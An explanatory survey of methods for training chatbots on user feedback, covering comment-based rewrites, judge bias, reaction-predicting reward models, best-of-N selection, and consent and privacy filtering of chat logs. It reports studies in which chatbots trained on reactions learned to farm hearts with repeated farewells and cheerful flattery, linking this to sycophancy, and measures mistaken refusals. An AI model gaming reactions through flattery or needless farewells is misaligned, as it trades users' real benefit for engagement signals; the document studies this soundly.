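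They used SFT to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 50,000 of these examples. The baseline was the same kind of model trained on conventional human-written data.

| Measure | Baseline | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, Tencent Cloud | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Share of code written by the model, Tencent Cloud | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Suggestions accepted, external users | 25.0% | 37.6% |
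| Share of code written by the model, external users | 36.1% | 40.6% |

The suggestions probably improved, because the acceptance rate and the share of code written by the model both rose. If the model had raised its acceptance rate only by withholding low-confidence suggestions, it would normally have written a smaller share of the code. The gains among external users also suggest that the model learned more than the habits of one company's programmers. The Tencent Cloud figures cover five months in which the researchers kept changing the system, so they don't isolate the benefit of using programmers' final code.

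Echo relies on users who are responsible for the result. Even then, Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack to meet a deadline. The method is harder to apply to chat, because a person who gets an unsatisfactory explanation rarely writes a better one.

### Rewrites against fresh answers

A stronger model might avoid the original reply's fault even without reading the user's comment. To test this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new replies for each detected complaint. One was a rewrite based on the original reply and the comment, and the other answered the user's request without using either. A reward model then compared the two replies, once with access to the comment and once without.

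| Result | LMSYS, comment shown | LMSYS, comment hidden | WildChat, comment shown | WildChat, comment hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer beats original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Rewrite beats original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Rewrite beats fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The columns with the comment hidden are a harsh test because the reward model had no access to the complaint the rewrite was meant to fix. Showing the comment should have given the rewrite an advantage, but the rewrite still lost to the fresh answer slightly more often than it won.

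The researchers then used SFT to train two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations per version. They averaged the scores over five training runs, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training replies | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, fresh, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
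| LMSYS, fresh, after complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, rewrites | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, fresh, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, fresh, after complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, rewrites | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The fairest comparison is between training on the rewrites and training on fresh answers to the same requests. On MT-Bench, the rewrites led to better scores in three of four cases and practically tied in the fourth. On WildBench, they led to worse scores in all four, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training.

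Liu and colleagues report that all the MT-Bench differences between training with the comments and training on fresh answers to random requests were statistically significant, and they take this as confirmation that the comments helped. But for Mistral with LMSYS data, the score was lower with the comments (5.86) than with the fresh answers (6.02).

They suggest that rewrites teach a model to guess at unstated wishes. That may help with MT-Bench's short questions but hurt on WildBench, where requests are about five times as long and already explain what the user wants. Faulty detection could also produce this pattern. In their hard test, only 30% of the messages the detector labelled negative were actually negative. If the training data was similar, many of the rewrites added the user's next request to the previous answer. A model trained on them would learn to do things nobody had asked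 for, which is especially harmful when instructions are detailed.

### When the judge prefers the unfixed reply

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that comments help and that the usual evaluations miss the benefit. Their 2026 study used 1,000 complaints from real conversations, excluding those that wouldn't apply to other users. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revised the original replies twice, once with the comment and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without the comment.

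| Result on real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without the comment | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed with the comment | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the comment | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the fixed reply when only the comment led to a fix | 34.0% | 54.0% |

The last row covers cases in which, according to the first check, only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem. There were 215 such cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 274 for Qwen3-8B. In 62.8% of the Gemini 3 Flash cases, the judge chose the revision that had not fixed the problem.

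The researchers give two reasons. Without a comment, the models made more changes to style, such as tone and formatting, which the judge favoured. The judge also seemed to have trouble recognising fixes that a similar model couldn't have found alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the fixed reply 87.7% of the time when the error could be fixed without a comment, and 72.2% when the fix required one.

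The evidence for this bias is much stronger on replies in which the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, because they knew what a correct fix looked like. A person's labels agreed well with the automatic check (kappa 0.81). In cases where only the comment had led to a fix, the judge chose the fixed reply 54.6% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.8% for Qwen3-8B. When it compared the damaged replies with the undamaged originals, it chose the originals at least 96% of the time. The judge could therefore detect the errors, but often missed them when the two replies also differed in other ways.

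### How strong the real-data evidence is

On the real conversations, the kappa between the human labels and the automatic check was only 0.24, from 63 usable samples. Kappa can be low when most cases have the same label, so the check may still have agreed with most of the human labels. For example, if the human labels and the check had each marked 80% of the revisions as fixed, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 76% of them.

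Errors at that rate matter most in the cases where the check found that only one revision had worked. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 cases, only the revision made with the comment fixes the problem, and in the other 900, both revisions succeed or both fail. A check that is wrong about 10% of revisions would correctly identify 81 of the 100. It would also wrongly add 81 of the 900, because one mistake can make two revisions with the same result look different. Half of the selected cases would then be wrong, and a judge that preferred the supposedly unfixed reply in those cases wouldn't be wrong to do so.

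The check is also designed in a way that favours the revision written with the user's comment in its instructions, because it tests whether each of the two revisions did what that comment asked for. If the user was mistaken, following the comment would still count as a fix. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that the real-data figures are only approximate for this reason. They also found that people struggled to compare such long replies directly, so they have no human verdicts on the pairs to compare with the judge's.

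The rise from 70% to 89% is therefore good evidence that models follow comments, but weaker evidence that the replies improved. The results with inserted errors are stronger evidence that an accurate comment can improve a reply.

This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, because a useful comment can improve a poor draft and still leave it worse than a fresh answer. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' baseline, the model revised the original reply without the comment, whereas in Liu and colleagues' baseline it saw neither the comment nor the original. Liu and colleagues' rewrites may have lost to that baseline partly because GPT-4o-mini kept weak passages that it would never have written itself.

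That would also help explain why Jin and colleagues found a benefit. The same model wrote and rewrote their drafts, so starting again offered less of an advantage. They also filtered the rewrites and tested the results against individual users' preferences, which the comments help reveal.

### Better replies and better models

Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model in either experiment. They expect their findings to carry over to training, but improving a reply is easier than improving a model, because the rewrite can draw on the user's comment and the trained model has to answer other people without it. Training helps only if the model learns something from the correction that applies to new requests.

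Comments that could each produce a better reply in their own conversation could have different effects on a model finetuned on those replies. A comment that the reply left out a one-year limit could teach the model to include every condition it has been given, which would be useful in many other tasks. A correction to the name of one software library might teach it little beyond that name. A request to make a recipe vegan could make the model worse for everyone who eats meat.

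Judge bias might explain some of Liu and colleagues' disappointing WildBench scores. If rewriting with a comment produces plainer replies, a model trained on them may also write plainly, and a judge biased towards polished formatting would score it lower. But GPT-4 judged both benchmarks and favoured the rewrites on MT-Bench. The bias would have to affect WildBench's long requests much more than MT-Bench's short ones, and nobody has tested that.

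A decisive experiment would start with complaints that people have confirmed are genuine, correct and relevant to other users. One model would then write four replies to each original request:

- A fresh answer.
- A revision of the faulty reply without the comment.
- A revision with the comment.
- A revision with a comment from an unrelated conversation.

The second and third versions would show what the comment adds. The first would show whether the faulty draft makes the writer's reply worse. The fourth would show whether the benefit comes from the comment's content or just from telling the writer to make a specific change.

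The researchers would apply the same filters to each version and keep only the requests whose four replies all passed, so that every version had the same requests. They would finetune several copies of one model on each version, then repeat the experiment with a stronger writer. The tests would use new requests from other users and, where possible, checks that need no judge, such as running code or verifying a known answer. For writing and advice, people who knew what the user wanted would compare the replies without knowing which model had written them.

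The test would also have to be large, because with 500 pass-or-fail questions and pass rates near 50%, two equally good models could differ by about six points by chance if their mistakes were unrelated. If training on revisions made with the right comment produced a better model than training on revisions made without it, the comment would be worth keeping for training. If the comment improved the revisions but not the model, developers could still use comments to repair individual replies, but would do better to train on fresh answers.

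## Predicting user reactions to choose training examples

Developers can use a user's comment to rewrite a reply, but most replies get no reaction. A user-signal model lets developers choose training examples even for requests whose original replies nobody rated. It is a reward model trained on the reactions users left, and it predicts how a user would react to a new reply, such as by adding a heart or clicking thumbs-up. The chatbot writes several new replies to a logged request, the user-signal model scores them, and the developer trains the chatbot on the highest-scoring one.

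1. Label the logged replies. A reply that got a heart is a positive example, and a reply that didn't is a negative one.
2. Rebalance the data. If one reply in a thousand has a heart, a classifier that always predicts "no heart" is right 99.9% of the time and useless, so developers raise the share of positive examples.
3. Train a classifier, usually a small language model that outputs a single score. Its input is the conversation and the reply, without the user's next message, which won't exist for a new reply.
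4. Have the current chatbot write several replies to each prompt.
5. Keep the reply with the highest score, provided that it is above a threshold.
6. Train on the kept replies with SFT, or pair the best and worst candidates for DPO. Another option is to use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Choosing the highest-scoring of N candidates is called best-of-N sampling. A product can also do this while answering users, which requires more computation for every reply but doesn't change the chatbot's parameters.

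A larger N gives the chatbot more chances to write a good reply, but also more chances to write a bad one that the scorer overrates. Suppose 1% of candidates are needless farewells and the scorer always ranks them first. Best-of-4 would then choose a farewell for 3.9% of prompts, best-of-16 for 14.9% and best-of-100 for 63%. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses the effect of N for questions with checkable answers. The effect depends on whether correct or incorrect replies dominate among the very highest scores, and extra samples can make the results worse when the scores of incorrect replies vary widely.

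Repeated training compounds the selection. If a chatbot learned to reproduce its selected replies in exactly the same proportions, two rounds of best-of-4 would have the same effect as one round of best-of-16.

### What a rebalanced score means

Rebalancing changes what the scores mean. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies and 1,000 of them get a heart. To make replies with hearts 10% of the training data, the developer keeps all 1,000 and a random 9,000 of the other 999,000, or one in 111.

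If the classifier gives a reply a score of 0.5, about half of the similar replies in the training data had a heart. But each training example without a heart stands for 111 replies in the logs, so in real use about one similar reply in 112 (0.9%) would get a heart.

The same correction works for any score. It uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

```
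real odds = score / (1 − score) × (1/999) / (1/9)
```

Here the odds of a heart are 1/999 in the logs and 1/9 in the training data, so even a score of 0.9 corresponds to a real chance of only about 7.5%.

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) notes that this kind of correction needs no additional data. However, it is exact only if the developer drops examples at random. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that it did not fix the scores when the extra positive examples were synthesized by blending real ones.

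The correction never changes the order of the scores, so a developer who only wants the highest-scoring of four replies can skip it. It matters when someone reads the score as a probability, or combines scores from two classifiers that were rebalanced differently.

### Why silence isn't disapproval

Even a corrected score is the chance of a heart, not the chance that the user was pleased. A low score could belong to an excellent reply in a kind of conversation where almost nobody leaves hearts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate the two parts:

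```
chance of a reaction = chance that the user is pleased
                       × chance that a pleased user reacts
```

Their main example is that people often copy a good answer to a factual question to use elsewhere, but rarely copy a line from a casual chat, even one they enjoyed.

Suppose 80% of users are pleased with the replies, both when they ask factual questions and when they chat casually. If half of the pleased users copy the factual answers, then a user who didn't copy one still has a 67% chance of having been pleased. If only 1% of pleased users copy anything from a casual chat, the chance stays at about 80%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the absence of copying. Labelling all uncopied replies "bad" would be wrong most of the time.

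Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, estimates both chances for each reply and counts a reply without a reaction as partly good and partly bad. They tested it by simulating reactions on datasets that already had ratings. ImplicitRM explained 31% and 52% of the variation in the true labels on two datasets, compared with 12% and 15% for a model that treated silence as disapproval.

Real logs have the same problem as thumbs ratings, because they show how often people react but not how many were pleased. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of who was pleased and who was inclined to react are correct, but checking those estimates requires information from outside the logs.

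Best-of-N sampling avoids part of the difficulty if people's inclination to react depends only on the conversation, because it is then the same for all the candidate replies and can't affect which one is chosen. But a single threshold for all conversations would still fill the training data with topics that attract reactions. And if a reply can make people more inclined to react, the wrong candidate may be chosen.

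### Meta's heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on heart reactions. Users add a heart by pressing and holding a reply, which they do for about 0.1% of messages.

The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to come back. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like the product may give more hearts. A 10-point difference is also 100 times the average share of hearts.

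They trained the classifier, P[Love], on 1 million examples, 10% of which had hearts. On later conversations, a randomly chosen reply with a heart scored higher than a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time. The replies in these comparisons came from different conversations, so the classifier could do well by recognising the kinds of conversation in which people leave hearts, even if it couldn't tell a better reply from a worse one.

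Han and colleagues examined a related worry with a public dataset of preference pairs. They kept one reply from each pair at random, labelled it good or bad, and trained a classifier on these single replies. It was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two replies than a model trained on the full pairs. Because the choice of reply was random, recognising the conversation couldn't help the classifier predict the label, whereas in live logs it can.

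The classifier did predict how users would react to whole models. The researchers had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in its rate of heart reactions in a live A/B test, in which users are randomly assigned to different versions. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. However, none of these versions had been trained to raise the score, and a measure that predicts well can stop doing so once a model is trained to raise it.

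Next, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using best-of-4 sampling. The versions differed only in the weight on P[Love]. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on expert annotators' judgments.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
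| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Mistaken refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the A/B test. At a base rate of 0.1%, a 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 95% interval for that rise is about 19% to 37%, and for the smaller rise it is about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one user may send many.

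Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 16% at the highest weight. The helpfulness score has no natural zero, so the percentage shows that replies became less helpful but not by how much.

Farewells are one kind of reply that makes people more inclined to react. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies.

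Still, farewells probably explain little of the rise in hearts. If replies containing "bye" kept getting twice as many hearts as usual, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. The most likely cause of the rest is tone. The new replies were about as long as the old ones but more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the heart rate rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

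P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies. The 28% increase is therefore good evidence that users reward a warm tone with hearts, but not that the chatbot's answers improved. Even if hearts caused people to return, the earlier correlation implies that a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% would increase the odds of retention by only about 0.02%.

P[Love] also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Removing such examples with a safety classifier made little difference, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead. To address the farewells, they suggest counting the heart score only when a reply's helpfulness score is already high, so that goodbyes are rewarded only when they are appropriate.

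### CharacterFlywheel

A later project at Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

After each release, the researchers selected new training prompts from users' conversations. They removed private and unsafe material, then pruned near-duplicates by comparing numerical representations of the text. They made sure that at least 10% of the sample came from the first turn of a conversation and that no character supplied more than 3%. In an A/B test of two models that differed only in their reinforcement learning prompts, the model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations got 10.6% more engagement per active user than the model trained on older prompts.

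Trained annotators then compared pairs of replies, and their choices trained the preference model that provided the main reward. The researchers preferred annotations to user signals because they could control the quality of the annotations, whereas the signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The preference model also needed regular updates. A version trained on data up to September 2024 matched the annotators' choice in 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch, but only 57.5% from a December batch.

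To build SFT data, a program sampled several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one if its score passed a threshold. For reinforcement learning, the researchers favoured prompts whose candidate replies differed most in score, since these leave the most room for improvement. Picking the prompts whose replies had the lowest average scores had given four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because long conversations received low scores regardless of quality.

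In the live test of version 12, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the product, fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model usually scored its replies to users' prompts higher than the previous version's. The researchers routinely measured how often a new version's reply scored higher in this comparison. On prompts from users, successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of the time, and version 12 won 70.7%. On prompts from internal testers, it won only 43.7%.

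Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. That limit is based on one failure and a few successes, so it isn't a reliable threshold for other developers. The gap between the two sets of prompts is a more general warning sign that any team can look for before a release.

The researchers also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue within 10 minutes. They give four reasons against using such models directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, based mainly on thumbs:

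- Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and click on the final answer. Training on the clicks would discourage a chatbot from asking whether "inactive" means no logins or no purchases.
- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT after its GPT-4o update.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can predict reactions by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
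- The classifiers pay too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply.

The use case and the user's earlier mood are the same for every candidate reply to a prompt, so neither should determine which candidate is chosen in best-of-N sampling. But a classifier that relies on them has learned little about replies. The biases against questions and towards farewells affect the choice because they concern the content of the reply. The researchers used only the predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, as extra scores for ranking SFT candidates.

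### Engagement and benefit

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (the average share of the test period in which users were active) and 19.4% in depth. Because users were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that the new versions made people use the product more. Some of the gain came from adding image generation on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% on its own, rather than from better conversation.

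The tests don't show that people were better off. Someone may keep chatting because they enjoy the company, because they find it hard to stop or because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, and all three would increase depth. Depth also leaves out users who never engaged, so a version that drove away casual users could score higher. It would be a poor measure for the database assistant, since a good conversation there would be short. A week is too short to reveal effects on sleep, work or friendships, and neither measure includes users' own judgment of whether the time was well spent.

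Other measurements of quality were mixed. Mistaken refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5% across the 15 versions, but version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of difficult maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model of the same size.

Even measures of engagement can disagree. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) trained models to predict user reactions on Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters, and used them to pick the best of four replies in live conversations. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new version, and a third whether both would happen.

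| Predicted event | Conversation length | Users retained after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. Users who request a new version of a reply are judging that particular reply, but people stop chatting for many reasons unrelated to the reply.

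The same year, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried the length and sentiment of users' next messages as signals. They trained classifiers on 3.1 million BlenderBot 3 replies and used each classifier to choose the best of 20 candidates. Crowdworkers preferred replies chosen to attract a message of at least 20 words 43% of the time, and the original chatbot's replies 31% of the time. Choosing replies to get any answer brought no improvement and raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, perhaps because people write back when provoked. Choosing replies predicted to get a joyful answer lowered the share from 17% to 8.5%. Pang and colleagues point out that avoiding controversy may also keep people from discussing injustice or misfortune.

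### Richer signals than a click

Some signals don't depend on users deciding to react. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers as they read chatbot replies, and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. But a score that requires this data can be computed only for replies that somebody has read, not for new candidates. Few people would also want an ordinary chatbot to watch them through a webcam.

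Follow-up messages are easier to obtain and contain more detail than a heart. The *WildReward* researchers used them to train reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 186,000 replies from WildChat. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each follow-up and placed the user's reaction on a four-level scale:

1. The user rejects the reply.
2. The user corrects an error.
3. The user builds on the reply with interest.
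4. The user is clearly satisfied.

They used ordinal regression, which learns the order of the levels without assuming that they are equally far apart. The reward model estimates the probabilities that a reply belongs above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, and the score is 1 plus the sum of the three. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. A classifier that predicts only hearts would treat a reply with one small error the same as a useless reply.

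The researchers also compared datasets of equal size, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other. The more diverse data produced a better reward model at each size they tried, probably because a model trained on data from few people learns their particular tastes and habits of complaint. A developer with a fixed training budget therefore has a reason to take a few replies from each of many users instead of many from the most active ones.

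A small group of labels can greatly affect a model's preferences. Users sometimes complained about justified refusals, and the researchers corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. The corrections prevented a serious bias against refusing but introduced a milder bias toward it. Training the 4-billion-parameter model without them lowered its accuracy at preferring a justified refusal to an unsafe answer from 90.4% to 28.5%, but raised its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal from 72.0% to 97.0%.

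On public tests of reward models, the larger version did best when the wrong answer was more attractively written, choosing correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. On RewardBench, a widely used general test, it scored 86.0%, well below the top score of 95.1%.

Some of the labels may reflect gpt-oss-120b's opinion rather than users' reactions, because its instructions allowed it to judge the reply itself when a follow-up was unclear. In those cases, it was told to label a good reply as level 3 and a poor one as level 1. Training on only the clear reactions would show how much they contributed to the results.

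Finally, the researchers used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 20,000 prompts. In the offline version, the original Llama wrote four replies to each prompt before training, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. In the online version, the model being trained wrote eight new replies to each prompt during training. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 58.6 with offline training and to 62.6 with online training. Online training with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, raised it to 60.4.

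The researchers think offline training failed because the model changed during training and the stored replies no longer resembled what it would write. The online version also had twice as many candidates to choose from, which could explain part of its better performance.

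## Filtering the records before training

The developer should check every record before training, whether it comes from a rating, a rewrite or a user-signal model's top choice. Every check removes some good records along with the bad ones.

| Check | What it removes | What it can wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Chats whose users haven't allowed training | Nothing, but the people who remain may be unrepresentative |
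| Personal data | Names, addresses, account numbers, passwords | Dates and numbers that the answer depends on |
| Harmful requests | Requests for dangerous help, and praise for giving it | Legitimate questions about drugs, crime or security |
| Duplicates | Repeated or nearly identical records | Requests that differ in one important condition |
| Unclear or contradictory labels | Feedback that doesn't show what was wrong | Correct complaints that few users make |
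| Stylistic shortcuts | Pairs in which length or emoji could explain the choice | Pairs in which length was the real fault |

The consent check comes first because the developer may have no right to use a record without consent. Personal data should be removed before contractors or another company's model read the text. Removing duplicates early leaves fewer labels for a person or a large model to judge. Stylistic checks come last because they compare statistics across the whole dataset, and every earlier filter changes those statistics.

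Nie and colleagues followed a similar order of steps for Meta's characters and finished by adjusting the mix of languages, regions, conversation lengths and user goals to match either real traffic or chosen targets.

### Consent and retention

In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train on some consumer chats and have special rules for chats with feedback. The table summarises OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

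| Company | Ordinary chats | Chats with feedback | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Deletes chats within 30 days of the user deleting them, unless it has already de-identified them or needs them for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Trains on them if the user allows it | Stores the whole conversation and may train on it | Deletes chats within 30 days of the user deleting them; keeps training data for up to 5 years and feedback for 5 years |
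| Google | May use them while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Collects the last 24 hours of chats, even if the setting is off | Deletes chats after 18 months by default; keeps reviewed chats for up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them |

A user who clicks thumbs-down can therefore share much more than an opinion of one reply. Google also collects any uploads and connected-app data in those 24 hours of chats. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat. Developers need context to interpret a rating, but many users probably think they are sending a single vote. Frik and colleagues found that privacy notices usually appeared only after the user had clicked. A more cautious developer could keep only the turns up to the rated reply and any follow-up that explains the rating.

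OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in, and it shows API customers a thumbs-down button in its testing tool only after the account owner has enabled sharing. Feedback on workplace tasks may therefore be scarce in the remaining data.

Users can also change their consent after their chats have entered the training data. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, switching off training keeps a user's stored and new chats out of future training runs. It doesn't affect runs that have already started or models already trained on those chats. Anthropic may also still improve its safety models using chats that its safety classifiers flag. Developers therefore need to check consent both when they log a conversation and each time they assemble a dataset.

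All three companies separate some data from users' accounts. This protects users' identities, but it can also prevent a company from finding a user's data if they later ask for it to be deleted. One solution is to give each record a random ID and store the link between the ID and the account separately, with stricter access controls. The developer can then find and delete the record, though the data is less anonymous while the link exists.

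Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, but the company must erase the data if it has no other legal basis for keeping it. The GDPR doesn't mention trained models, so it is less clear what a company must do about a model already trained on the data.

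Companies don't always rely on consent, though. Google cites its "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for using chats to improve its models, but asks for consent to use audio and Live recordings for the same purpose. Someone who doesn't want Google to use their typed chats this way therefore has no consent to withdraw, but may have a right to object.

A user's consent doesn't cover other people mentioned in the chat. If someone pastes in a colleague's email and asks for a reply, the colleague hasn't agreed to the email being used for training.

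### Human reviewers

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. For each prompt, the contractors summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. Internal documents show that one aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and in some cases where they live. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter model, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through.

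The other two companies also use human reviewers. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic does so for users who switch the setting on, after removing account identifiers. Google's notice warns users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Turning off "Keep activity" stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve Google's services, unless the user submits feedback. Reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons.

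Constantin argues that OpenAI had to tell users about the reviewers when it collected their chats. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient can't identify them. That case was between two EU bodies and didn't concern chatbots, so applying the ruling to OpenAI is Constantin's interpretation. OpenAI didn't answer when Cox asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but pointed to a help page after the article appeared.

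Memory summaries help reviewers judge what a user wanted, but they can identify a person even after names are removed, for example by describing the only vet on a small island. Developers could limit the summaries to preferences that matter for the request, such as a wish for short answers.

### How well automatic removal works

Privacy Filter looks for eight kinds of private information, including names, addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports that the filter found 98% of the personal data in the PII-Masking-300k benchmark, and that 94% of what it flagged was correct. The benchmark's text is synthetic, and *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) attributes many of the filter's apparent mistakes to errors in the benchmark's labels.

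Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the public version on 32 other benchmarks. Its results varied widely:

| English test text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General synthetic text | 86% | 85% |
| Customer support | 46% | 84% |
| Financial documents | 64% | 49% |
| Medical consultations | 32% | 82% |

These differences in recall add up over a conversation. Suppose a record contains five personal details and the filter misses each one independently. With 98% recall, there is about a 10% chance that at least one detail remains. With 82% recall, the chance is about 63%.

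The precision score on medical text is misleadingly low. Hsu and Berlin (2026) explain in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* that this benchmark labels only identifiers that refer to the text's author, so removing a doctor's name lowers a filter's precision. Uppala also required exact boundaries, so removing most but not all of an address counted as a failure.

Privacy Filter did best on email addresses and phone numbers, which have regular formats, and worst on postal addresses and people's names. It also did poorly on some scripts. On a test of names in general text, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. The filter is meant to leave public information alone, which may explain some of the low English score, but not the much lower scores in Farsi and Ukrainian.

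Benchmarks also define personal data differently. One benchmark that Hsu and Berlin examined labels "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel 77 public datasets using detailed definitions, then trained a small detector on the relabeled data. To compare detectors, they set each one's threshold using 100,000 real WildChat conversations, because a detector that does well on benchmarks may flag far too much ordinary text.

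The detector had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons with larger models, even under the benchmarks' original labels. It covers only 12 kinds of structured identifier, such as phone and passport numbers, so a developer would need another tool for names and home addresses.

Developers can test a filter on a hand-labelled sample of their own logs in each language, and the same labels can help train a better one. In Uppala's tests, a conventional language model outperformed Privacy Filter after training on about 500 labelled examples of general English text. It needed about 100 examples for customer support text in French, German or Spanish, and about 1,000 for medical text, where its lead was still tiny. All of this text was synthetic, so real chats might require more examples.

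Removing too much can ruin a record. In OpenAI's demonstration, Privacy Filter masks a product's launch date in a work email. If the user had asked how many weeks were left until the launch, the record would no longer contain the date needed to answer. Placeholders in the target would also teach the chatbot to write "[PRIVATE_DATE]". Replacing each detail with a realistic invented one avoids both problems, provided the input and the target use the same replacement.

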